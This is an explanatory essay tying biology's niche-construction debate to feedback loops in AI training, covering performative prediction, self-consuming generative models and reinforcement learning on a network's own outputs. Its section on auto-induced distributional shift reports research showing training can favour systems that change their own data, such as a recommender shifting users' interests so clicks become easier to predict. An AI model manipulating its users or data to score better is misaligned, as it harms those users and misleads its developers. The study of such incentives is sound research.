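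The value of k also needs an explanation. If selection favoured animals that build, a defender of Mayr can treat k as another product of selection. This defence is harder to make for dairy farming, which does not depend on a special gene.

Laland and his co-authors believe that real cases usually involve some d. They expected many biologists to disagree. When Haig wrote that nothing in his view denied development an important role, they took this as confirmation that he meant something closer to the weaker role of turning genes into bodies.

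### Does reciprocal causation tangle inquiry?

In *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design*, Gardner bases his objection on the other meaning of "ultimate", in which an ultimate explanation is an account of what a trait is for. He fears that under reciprocal causation the line between proximate and ultimate explanations will become so blurred that the distinction means nothing, leaving biologists with entangled causes and no way to make progress.

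Every event has causes that run back indefinitely, so there is some reason to fear that causal loops would make research impossible. Laland and his co-authors answered that scientists always have to decide how far back to trace causes. A bout of sexual selection might begin with a mutation in males, a new environment that alters what females prefer, or a bias already present in the females' senses. Biologists treat these as rival hypotheses and test them, and they can describe what happens next with coupled equations, so causal loops have not prevented them from developing a theory of sexual selection.

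The disagreement has more substance when it concerns human cooperation. Gardner is among those who class imitation and punishment as proximate causes, and in 2011 he and his colleagues objected that such mechanisms do not explain why people evolved to find punishment rewarding. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) raised the same concern about work on cooperation, transmitted culture and epigenetics (changes in gene activity that do not alter the DNA sequence) in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*.

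Laland and his co-authors replied that punishment can be a mechanism today and a source of selection over the following centuries. If cheating gains a person 2 units and a punisher takes away 5, cheating brings a net gain on average only when a cheat meets a punisher less than 40 per cent of the time. Above that rate, punishment favours people who are less inclined to cheat, whether the inclination is passed on through genes or teaching.

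The punishers may themselves have drawn on an older sense of fairness, which could have evolved because people who returned favours did better. Laland and his co-authors accept this but deny that that sense of fairness would be a complete explanation, because they think this kind of cooperation does not evolve without social norms to stabilise it.

Gardner is right that the pleasure of punishing doesn't explain its own evolution, but he is wrong to infer that punishment belongs only on the proximate side. Punishment in one generation can help explain the inclinations of a later one, and most of the confusion goes away once we specify which generation each belongs to. His definition also doesn't answer the historical question, since someone can know exactly what a trait is for without knowing how it arose.

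### Extended phenotypes and by-products

Richard Dawkins had raised different doubts in 2004. He thought two older categories, the extended phenotype and the incidental by-product, already covered most of niche construction. In *Three Kinds of Niche Construction*, Aaby and Ramsey cite him for a further doubt, shared by many sceptics, about whether the effects last long enough and feed back strongly enough to matter.

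The sorting into categories is the weaker part of this defence. Advocates reply in *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, part of an online guide to the theory, that organisms' effects on their surroundings also come from by-products, flexible behaviour and traits acquired during life, and that these can change selection as much as an adaptation can. They see no reason to assume that selection always comes first. A defender can say that selection produced the beaver's urge to build, but the animals it acted on were already changing the places where they lived.

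A companion page, *Multiple routes to adaptation*, stresses that earthworms inherit processed soil as well as a genetic tendency to process it. The extended phenotype covers the inherited tendency but not the inherited soil.

The doubt about persistence is harder to answer in general, because the answer is empirical and varies by case. The spider's web fits Dawkins's view, because only the genetic tendency to build it lasts, but the earthworm's soil and the beaver's lake do not, because they themselves last.

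Aaby and Ramsey are more sympathetic to the concept of niche construction than Dawkins is, and would widen its definition. Meerkat sentries, for example, watch for predators while the others feed, which changes the dangers the group faces without physically altering the habitat or moving any animal to a new one. Aaby and Ramsey would count this as niche construction, along with an organism's changes to its own features if they alter selection on it. The wider definition treats similar cases alike but makes the label even less informative. Training consists of changes to the network itself, so the definition might exclude hardly any training runs.

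### Is niche construction a process in its own right?

One prominent advocate of niche construction and four sceptics wrote *The niche construction perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) together to try to settle some of this dispute. They discussed whether niche construction is an evolutionary process, whether it matters as much as selection in explanations, and whether its advocates describe standard theory accurately. They did not reach agreement, partly, they concluded, because they used terms such as "evolutionary process" differently.

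In the narrow sense of the term, an evolutionary process has to change gene frequencies directly. Migration does this when animals arrive carrying different genes, but building a dam does not, because gene frequencies change only once some beavers leave more offspring than others. Advocates of niche construction also count anything that systematically biases selection, which includes building the dam. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether dam building is an evolutionary process even when they agree on all the facts about the beavers.

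In *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, Caleb Hazelwood (2023) partly supports both sides. He distinguishes the weak claim that organisms and environments affect each other from the strong claim that the processes of niche construction and natural selection cause each other. He considers the weak claim indisputable. But he argues that the strong claim fails if natural selection is a population-level process made up of what individuals do and what happens to them, because niche construction is then part of selection, and a part does not cause the whole it belongs to.

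Hazelwood borrows an illustration from the philosopher James Woodward. Total cholesterol includes low-density cholesterol, so nobody can change the low-density kind while holding the other kinds and the total fixed. The low-density kind is therefore part of the total rather than a cause of it. Hazelwood then imagines three types of organism, A, B and C, that are equally fit until an A alters the environment. After that, A does better than B, B does better than C, and the Cs eventually die out. Hazelwood counts the alteration as part of this bout of selection, although it looks like the cause.

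Some philosophers deny that selection is a cause and, like Rama, treat it as a statistical pattern. Hazelwood replies that this view rules out the strong claim even more directly, because something that causes nothing cannot be part of a causal loop.

He still agrees with the advocates that niche construction deserves to be called an evolutionary process, because the A's alteration helps cause the later change in the population. The argument about parts and wholes is most persuasive when the building and the selection happen at the same time. It is less persuasive for soil that worms made a century ago, because a dead worm's burrowing is hard to count as part of the selection now occurring among living worms. The weak claim is enough for such cases if it includes dates.

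### Feedback that biologists already study

Many evolutionary ecologists are puzzled by the campaign, because they have worked on feedback for decades. They agree with Laland that feedback is important and common, but deny that the field has overlooked it.

Ronald Fisher's 1930 account of the sex ratio is a good example. If 20 males and 80 females together produce 160 young, the males average 8 offspring each and the females average 2, because each of the young has one father and one mother. A parent can therefore expect more grandchildren from a son than from a daughter, and genes that bias litters towards sons become more common. As they do, males become less scarce and the advantage of sons shrinks, until it disappears when the sexes are equal in number. This is negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common.

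Selection can also favour traits that are already common. Predators learn to avoid the usual warning pattern of the *Heliconius* butterflies in their area, so a butterfly with a rare pattern is more likely to be attacked. In Fisher's theory of runaway sexual selection, females with a strong preference tend to have young that inherit both the preference and the male trait, so each helps the other to spread. Ecologists also study cases in which genetic change alters the size of a population, which in turn alters selection.

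In a 2005 review of their book, Edmund Brodie accused Odling-Smee and colleagues of attacking a straw man. He thought few biologists regarded selection as a fixed template unaffected by organisms. The long list of precedents supports him.

Laland and his co-authors reply that such studies usually include the feedback but omit development. Fisher's reasoning supports this, because it applies to any animal that meets his assumptions, however its parents come to have sons or daughters. It describes feedback to which development adds no direction. The ecologists answer that they omit development because it is hard to measure, and that their statistical methods can include it. For example, they already model flexible responses to the environment as traits that can evolve.

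Walmsley, Arif and Whitehead note that feedback is everywhere in ecological and evolutionary theory, but that researchers with observational data rarely measure it, partly because the standard tools for estimating causal effects seem incompatible with causes that run both ways. Experiments are safer because a researcher can alter the trait, the conditions that select it, or both, and see whether changing one affects the other. Ecologists have done this in some wild populations.

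So this defence succeeds against the charge that biologists ignored reciprocal causation. It does not show how much development contributes to reciprocal causation, because most of the models it cites were not built to measure that contribution.

### The lean distinction

Raphael Scholl and Pigliucci offer the most useful defence, and they concede the most. They keep only what they call a lean version of Mayr's distinction, which separates two questions without implying anything about whether development matters to evolution.

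Pigliucci explains in The Philosophers' Magazine that proximate and ultimate questions involve different comparisons. The proximate question about migration is why this bird flies south when an otherwise identical bird without a certain neural mechanism does not. The ultimate question is why these birds fly south when a population with a different history of selection does not. A fact about development may help to answer both questions.

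Scholl and Pigliucci also think that Mayr's critics argued against his distinction on the wrong grounds. Amundson had argued that an evolutionary explanation is incomplete without development, since evolution can change an adult only by changing how it develops. They reply that the same argument would require biochemistry in every evolutionary explanation, since chemistry also operates in every organism and selection changes that too. No explanation includes all the causes, and a good one leaves out those that make little difference to the answer.

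They similarly object that reciprocal causation is too broad a criterion, because some of it is always present, and too narrow, because it misses many of the biases in development that interest biologists. They ask when a biologist may treat selection as the main force and development as background, and answer that this is safe when variation is isotropic, meaning it has no preferred direction.

The direction in which a population evolves depends on heritable variation as well as selection. Leaving aside correlations between traits, the change in a trait in one generation is roughly the strength of selection on it multiplied by its heritable variance. Suppose that selection favours longer legs and thicker fur equally, with a strength of 0.1 for each. If both traits have a heritable variance of 1, both increase by 0.1, in line with selection. If fur has a variance of only 0.25, legs still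 increase by 0.1 but fur increases by just 0.025. Someone who knew only the strength of selection would expect equal increases and overestimate the change in fur.

Pigliucci says that variation is often not isotropic. When it isn't, development belongs in the ultimate explanation, which the lean distinction allows. The two camps then differ mainly over Mayr's vocabulary, which Laland thinks discourages biologists from considering development.

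The isotropy test doesn't cover niche construction. Earthworms could vary equally in every direction and still alter the soil conditions that affect their selection. Pigliucci allows that organisms' effects on their environments may sometimes provide the explanation as well. That requires a separate test of how strong those effects are.

Biased variation and niche construction can also occur together. Uller and Helantera (2017) distinguish constructed environments that affect fitness from developmental niche construction, in which resources from the parents and the growing individual help to generate heritable variation. A network that trains on its own answers may combine biased variation and niche construction in a similar way, because its current tendencies determine which answers it produces, and those answers supply the material for its next update.

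### Four questions that decide a case

In *Reciprocal Causation and the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis* (2019), Andrew Buskell separates three arguments that Laland and colleagues make with the concept of reciprocal causation, and identifies empirical, explanatory and methodological issues in the dispute. The empirical issue is how often organisms strongly affect their own selection. The explanatory issue is whether the explanation of a particular trait suffers if it omits that effect. The methodological issue is whether biologists should presume feedback until someone shows that it is negligible, as Laland and colleagues proposed in 2011. A biologist could accept that earthworms affect their own selection and still reject this general presumption.

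The two sides have not drawn up a joint list of tests. But their concessions leave four questions that both have reason to accept as decisive for a given trait:

1. Does the trait change its own selection? Altering the surroundings is not enough if the same variants do best afterwards.
2. Does the change persist, or recur reliably, for long enough to affect which variants spread?
3. Does it add a direction that earlier selection does not explain?
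4. Does leaving it out spoil the explanation?

The answers differ from case to case, even among familiar examples.

| | Changes its own selection? | Persists? | Adds direction? | Does leaving it out spoil the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex ratio | Yes | Yes, until the numbers even out | No | Yes, for the feedback; no, for development |
| Stickleback pelvis | Not through its effect on the lake | Does not apply | Yes, if the gene's high mutation rate is the cause | Yes, on the same condition |
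| Spider's web | It changes selection on the spider's other traits | Only because spiders keep building webs | Little sign of it | Yes, for the dummy spiders that some species add |
| Dairy farming | It changes selection on the digestion of milk | Yes, through teaching and imitation | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | Yes |

The concession about repeated bouts makes the third question unavoidable. It is usually the hardest to answer, because it requires knowing what earlier selection alone would have produced. The answer to the fourth depends on what someone wants to explain. For example, Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio requires feedback, but it is complete without an account of how an individual embryo becomes male.

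## How to find the feedback loops in a training run

The code of a training run specifies what each update depends on, whereas nobody can list every selection pressure on an earthworm. Anyone who can read the code can therefore look for the paths by which a network's behaviour affects its own later parameters. A few paths lie outside the code, such as engineers' decisions to rewrite the reward function.

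### Unrolling the run

Feedback is easiest to trace if we unroll the run, which means drawing each step separately in order of time. If θ stands for the parameters and t numbers the steps, one step looks like this:

θₜ → outputs → data → scores → update → θₜ₊₁

Not every run has all of these arrows. To find out which ones it has:

1. List everything that goes into one update: the prompts, answers, scores and targets, and any opponents.
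2. For each item, ask whether it would have been different if the network's earlier parameters had been different and everything outside the network, including the random numbers, had stayed the same. If so, draw an arrow to it.
3. Follow the arrows forward and check whether they reach the parameters at a later step.

In every training run, even one on a fixed text, the old parameters affect the gradient and also directly affect the new parameters. Neither effect counts as feedback through the training signal, which requires the network to affect the data, scores or targets used to update it.

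In Zhong's self-grading run, for example, the prompts were fixed in advance, so no arrow leads to them. The parameters affected the scores by two paths, because the network both wrote and graded the answers. If a frozen copy had done the grading, only the path through the written answers would have remained.

Some arrows skip steps. A system may store answers and train on them a hundred updates later, or publish text that ends up in another model's training data.

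### What each arrow does

Laland and colleagues defined relocation (moving to different conditions) and perturbation (changing the conditions where one is) for organisms, so applying the terms to training is an extrapolation and needs a test that works for networks. One option is to take a single answer and ask whether it would be treated the same however the rest of the network's behaviour changed. If it would, the network only determines which of a fixed set of conditions it meets, and the arrow is a relocation. If the same answer would get a different score or face a different opponent, the arrow is a perturbation.

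Data that outlast the network that produced them and affect a later network are the counterpart of ecological inheritance, so one arrow can be both a perturbation and a case of inheritance.

| Training | Path back to the parameters | Kind of arrow | What would cut the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus | None through data, scores or targets | None | Nothing to cut |
| On-policy reinforcement learning, with fixed prompts and reward function | Parameters → answers → scores → update | Relocation, plus a perturbation if scores are relative to a group | Training on another network's answers |
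| Self-play | Parameters → opponent's moves → result → update | Perturbation; also inheritance if old versions stay in the pool of opponents | A fixed opponent, for the path through the opponent |
| Self-grading | Parameters → grades → update | Perturbation | An outside grader or a frozen copy |
| Synthetic pretraining data | Parameters → text → corpus → a later model's parameters | Ecological inheritance | Removing generated text from the corpus |

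The entry for reinforcement learning is mixed because the group average makes the reinforcement of a correct answer depend on how the network's other attempts turned out. Under the single-answer test this is a perturbation, but a mild one, because it changes how strongly an update favours correct answers, not which answers it favours.

In the last row, the path closes only across a series of models, each trained partly on what earlier ones wrote, because it never returns to the network that wrote the text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives an exact theory of such a series for very simple models, which predict each word from the previous few. Generated text enters a public record, filters such as ranking and moderation affect what stays there, and later models learn from the result. This is close to what biologists call ecological inheritance.

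An arrow shows only that influence is possible. If a company added one generated page to a corpus of a billion, the path would exist but hardly matter.

### Measuring the strength of a loop

The strength of a loop depends on how much the data change when the parameters change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this dependence mathematically for predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

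They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. In ordinary statistics, D is the same whatever θ is. Here, each retraining finds the model that would have done best on the data from the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), for z drawn from D(θₜ)

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of error. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss when each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

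Suppose a model is a single number θ, its prediction, and the loss is the squared error. The data have a fixed spread and a mean of 10 + 0.5θ. The best prediction under squared loss is the mean, so each retraining sets θₜ₊₁ = 10 + 0.5θₜ. The table shows the results of retraining from θ = 0, and how they change with other coefficients.

| Coefficient on θ | First three retrainings | Long-run result |
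|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10, 10, 10 | Stays at 10 |
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5 | Tends to 20 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4 | Diverges |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10 | Alternates for ever |

The limit of 20 is 10/(1 − 0.5). This has the same form as the resting point of the equations for organism and environment, with the coefficient in place of k. With a coefficient of 1.2, there is a stable point at −50, but retraining moves every other model further from it.

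Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence:

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points of the first must move to turn it into the second. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, and β limits how fast its gradient can change. The proof shows that retraining leaves two models at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below 1, every starting point leads to the same stable model. For squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. This matches the table, where retraining converges at 0.5 but not at 1.2 or −1.

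Most training runs take one small step between rounds of data collection instead of retraining to completion. Perdomo and colleagues show that this procedure also converges, though their guarantee requires weaker feedback than the one for full retraining. In the example, steps of size 0.1 give 2, 3.8 and 5.42, and eventually converge to the same value of 20.

### Stable is not the same as optimal

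In the example, the stable model is also the optimal one, because the prediction shifts the data without changing their spread. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining ends at 0.25, where the prediction is exactly right. The optimum is about 0.33, where the model exaggerates the coin's bias. The exaggeration makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which lowers the average loss from about 0.188 to 0.183. Ordinary retraining doesn't settle there because each round treats the data as fixed.

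According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), stable and optimal points can lie far apart even when D(θ) is simple. So when we explain how a network acquired a trait, we can't assume that the feedback improved the network's performance. A trait may persist only because it produces data that reproduce it.

The convergence condition is a limited guide to neural networks for two reasons. It assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere in the parameters, which is not true of a large network, and Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is dropped. It also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone uses it, which excludes a corpus that keeps the text of older models, or users whose tastes have changed. So nobody can look up ε for a language model and use it to tell whether the model will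 settle. The advice to measure how far the data move still applies.

### Strong feedback and changing tastes

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that most research on convergence has assumed a condition like this one. That research therefore covers weak feedback. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) deals with feedback of any strength. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Watch time then depends on both the video's quality, a stable signal that the model does not affect, and the model's own influence.

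Hardt adds a penalty δ for large predictions, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. Retraining now converges whenever the absolute value of the feedback coefficient is less than 1 + δ. In the example that diverged, a penalty of 1 gives predictions of 5, 8 and 9.8, which tend to 12.5. Hardt concludes that even if clicks are 90 per cent due to ranking and 10 per cent due to quality, retraining eventually orders the items by quality, although the predicted amounts still contain the feedback.

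This is reassuring only if feedback affects all items about equally. Hardt also treats the case where it doesn't. By his formula, without a penalty, a video with a quality of 1 and a feedback coefficient of 0.2 settles at 1/0.8 = 1.25. One with a quality of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.5 settles at 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and overtakes the better video.

He also offers a way to measure a loop's strength. If the feedback is linear and outside conditions are steady, three successive models are enough to calculate it. Models with values of 10, 15 and 17.5 differ by 5 and then by 2.5, so the feedback coefficient is 2.5/5, or 0.5. The method fails if the environment is changing for other reasons, because the ratio then reflects those changes as well as the feedback.

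*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the same model always produces the same data. In its mathematical model, a generator produces several candidates, a user picks one, and the next generator trains on the picks. The user's preferences then drift towards the new generator's average output. This drift is perturbation by the single-answer test, because a user who had seen different pictures would be more or less likely to pick the same picture.

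When the generator trains only on picked outputs, any item can take over completely if the generator and the user both start out sufficiently biased towards it. Mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source makes training end at the same point wherever it starts. The paper's bound on how far the picking can magnify a difference between two generators is never below 6, so a guarantee based on it requires outside data to make up more than five-sixths of each training set. Smaller shares may work in practice, since the bound describes the worst case.

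Feedback can also mislead people trying to measure it. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose predictions affect both its existing users and everyone who might join. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the people it has already influenced.

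### When training favours changing the data

A network may alter its data as a by-product, as snails in the Negev make soil, or because training has favoured networks that do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how to tell these cases apart. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's data caused by its own behaviour. For example, a system that predicts crashes causes such a shift if its warnings make drivers more careful. The data also shift when a system trained in summer is first used on a snowy road, but the system did not cause that change.

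Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not teach that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience, and revealed if it would.

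They built small tests in which an incentive was certainly present. In one, a network had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the right prediction for both was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at that step, but it made the next step easier by removing all the randomness from the first number.

Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never accepted an immediate cost for a later benefit, because the gradient reflects only the cost. Krueger and colleagues then tried population-based training, in which many networks train side by side and, at intervals, copies of the best 20 per cent replace the worst 20 per cent. With large populations, the networks often learned to accept the cost. The loss function had not changed, but the comparison between networks reflected the later benefit.

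In the other test, a network played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating reduced the immediate reward by ½ and increased the next turn's reward by 1, but the training method was supposed to ignore the next turn. Population-based training again taught some networks to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, did so even without a population. In three of five runs, cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90 per cent. A network that cooperates now has usually just cooperated on the previous turn, so good rewards tend to arrive while it is cooperating, and the method attributes them to the current move.

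These results show that the unrolled diagram may need to cover more than a single run. If developers train several networks and keep the best, their choice is another selection step and needs its own arrows. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists population-based training and economic competition among the pressures that could favour predictions that influence outcomes, even if nobody trains a model to produce them.

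The same group tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves the networks between copies of the environment so that a network that improves its surroundings leaves the benefit to the next one. This worked well in the small tests but not in their simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training produced more accurate predictions and also larger changes in users' interests. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change users, it isn't evidence of whether real recommenders do. It does show that the training method can affect how large the change is.

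Reinforcement learning differs from these cases because designers usually want the system to affect its later conditions. A robot that clears a path before walking down it changes its own later data without cheating. Whether an incentive to change the data is a fault depends on what the designers intended, which the diagram does not show.

### "Niche construction" in writing about AI

Several authors have connected evolution with learning, but often to explain evolution. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016), an opinion article, argues that new formal results allow biologists to apply learning theory to natural selection. On this view, evolution can draw on past experience somewhat as a learner does. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) had already discussed how the evolution of ecological relationships modifies the selective environment, which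 is the central idea of niche construction. Neither argument implies that a network in training constructs a niche.

Dalla Riva (2026) observes in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* that text written by language models enters later training data, so models partly construct the world they are supposed to represent. He calls this niche construction. His theorems hold that world fixed, so they leave out this feedback loop.

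He did test selection between models, by breeding small language models for their ability to tell valid computer code from code with scrambled brackets. Over 25 generations, the average share of bracketed code in their training recipes rose from 47 to 89 per cent. The models' behaviour did not change the test, so this was selection without niche construction.

Dalla Riva also treats a single training run as development, and reserves "evolution" for lineages of whole models that developers copy, modify or abandon. This supports the objection that a run resembles an animal growing up. If he is right, only the last row of the table of loops (and any self-play, grading or scoring that carries over from one model to the next) can involve niche construction in the strict biological sense. The arrows within a run would still exist, but a theory of development would have to explain them.

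Other uses of the term are looser and mostly concern AI systems after deployment. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, call coding agents niche constructors. This analogy is speculative, because an agent that changes a company's software affects its own selection only if those changes influence which models people train or keep. Likavčan (2026), in *Substrate-Agnostic 3x*, extends niche construction to agents made of any material, but he is writing about the search for extraterrestrial life and technology. Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Universe Learning Itself*, fit machine learning into a story that begins with the Big Bang, and describe their aim as conceptual rather than predictive. None of the three provides evidence that a network has shaped its own training.

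*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) reports an experiment on simulated agents that evolved, rather than on a network trained by gradients. The agents could release a chemical into their surroundings by using a little energy. In a sham version they used the same energy but no chemical appeared, so any difference between the two versions had to come from the chemical. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, the chemical had built up in the real version and was absent from the sham one. It had no detectable effect on the complexity of the agents' behaviour, which was 0.068 on the measure used in both versions and did not grow in either. The paper attributes the lack of growth to the agents' genomes, which were written in a fixed set of symbols, so the result may not hold for systems that can vary more freely.

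## Reinforcement learning on the network's own attempts

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, people choose a fixed list of problems and a fixed rule for scoring answers, and the network writes all the answers. The rule can only score answers the network produces, so the network's current behavior determines which answers training can reinforce and how often.

### Why common answers get a larger push

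Suppose a network has a few possible answers to a prompt. Each answer a has a reward r(a) and an adjustable number z(a), called its logit. The probability of the answer is

π(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(b)

where the sum runs over all the answers. Training tries to raise the average reward, r̄ = Σ π(b) r(b). A small increase in z(a) raises the probability of a at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other answer b at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

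∂r̄/∂z(a) = π(a) (r(a) − r̄)

In the policy gradient for a single choice, the gradient for an answer's logit is the answer's reward minus the average reward, multiplied by the network's current probability of giving that answer.

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so training estimates the gradient from a sample. Each sampled answer contributes (r(a) − r̄) times the gradient of log π(a), and the average of these contributions approaches the true gradient as the number of samples grows. The factor π(a) appears because the network draws the answers itself. If it gives one answer 69 times as often as another, the first has 69 times as many chances to be reinforced. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that these methods learn only from samples the current model generates.

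Take three answers with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and two networks that start with different habits.

| | Best answer | Second-best | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| First network: probability | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| First network: push on the logit | 0.006 | 0.121 | −0.127 |
| First network: probability after one update of size 1 | 0.0095 | 0.740 | 0.251 |
| Second network: probability | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
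| Second network: push on the logit | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.162 |
| Second network: probability after one update of size 1 | 0.341 | 0.406 | 0.253 |

Both networks have the same reward function, but in the first network the second-best answer gets about 21 times the push of the best one, while in the second network the best answer gets nearly 6 times the push of the second-best.

The first network also becomes less likely to give the best answer. The best answer's logit rises slightly, but the second-best answer's logit rises much more and takes probability from it. If we keep applying the exact gradient, the best answer's probability falls to about 0.2 per cent before recovering, and it needs more than a thousand updates to overtake the second-best. In the second network, it overtakes on the third update. Both networks would eventually reach the best answer, but if training stopped after 500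 updates, the first would still give the second-best answer more often. With 16 sampled attempts per update, an answer with a probability of 0.2 per cent appears in only about one update in 30, so in practice the first network could easily finish training while still rarely giving the best answer.

Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the logarithm of the ratio of two strategies' frequencies changes at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs, however common either is. The best answer would gain on the second-best at a rate of 0.4 from both starting points, and overtake it after about 10.6 units of time in the first network and 0.7 in the second. Under the policy gradient, the first network's best answer initially falls further behind the second-best, at a rate of about 0.12. An answer's frequency affects the ordinary policy gradient twice, once because common answers are sampled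 more often and again because a given change in a logit moves more probability when the answer is common. A variant called the natural policy gradient cancels the extra factor and recovers the replicator equation.

Rare answers are at a greater disadvantage in this kind of training than rare genotypes are under simple selection, though shared parameters complicate the calculation in a large network.

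### Problems that are too hard or too easy teach nothing

GRPO, the group-based method in Zhong's self-grading run, gets no signal from a problem when every answer in the group earns the same score. Suppose the network makes eight attempts, and each scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If it solves the problem with probability p, the chance of a usable signal is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that eight attempts give a signal |
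|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Making more attempts at each problem helps the network learn from hard problems. If the network solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts, 64 attempts have a 47 per cent chance of including at least one success to learn from.

GRPO's usual division by the spread of the scores also helps. One success in eight then counts for 2.65, and each of four successes in eight counts for 1. With large groups, the division changes the average push towards correct answers from p(1 − p) to the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the network's success rate on the problem. A problem it solves 50 per cent of the time then gets about 5 times the push of one it solves 1 per cent of the time, instead of about 25 times, so the push still depends on what the network can already do, but less strongly.

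Even if the list of problems never changes, the problems the network learns from change as it improves. Problems it solves 50 per cent of the time contribute most early on, but many of them contribute almost nothing once the network solves them nearly every time. Two networks with the same list and the same reward function can therefore learn from different problems.

### Does this training go beyond the base model?

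If rare answers get so little reinforcement, reinforcement learning might mostly make a network better at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each base model (the network before reinforcement learning) with its trained counterpart on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and problems with images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

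The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one run, pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while pass@256 steadily fell.

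Average accuracy can rise while coverage shrinks because all the problems share one set of parameters. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Training raises the first to 80 per cent and, as a side effect, lowers the second to 0.1 per cent. Average accuracy rises from about 16 to 40 per cent. But the base model would have a 92 per cent chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts, and the trained model only a 23 per cent chance. Yue and colleagues report accuracy distributions with this pattern, in which more problems were near 100 per cent and more were at exactly zero after training.

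With a large k, a model could reach a correct answer by lucky guessing. Guessing is almost impossible on programming tests, which gave the same result. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems.

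They also concluded that every line of reasoning the trained models used was already present in the base models. There is less direct evidence for this. One check measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and they did look like answers the base model tends to write. But the check covered only two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model. That is too few problems to support a claim about every line of reasoning, though the claim fits the finding that the base model also solved nearly all the problems the trained model solved.

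Six training algorithms gave similar results. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large enough k. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would change this, and their results don't establish a limit for later models.

Several replies dispute the general conclusion. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks and found that it could solve some tasks that the base model failed regardless of the number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that training can extend reasoning capacity when a curriculum introduces problems in stages. The signal formula suggests how stages could help. A problem that the network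 solves once in 10,000 attempts gives a signal in 0.08 per cent of groups of eight attempts. If practice on easier, related problems raises its chance of success to 5 per cent, the problem gives a signal in 34 per cent of groups. The base model's habits still limit what training can reinforce at the start, but each stage can move that limit.

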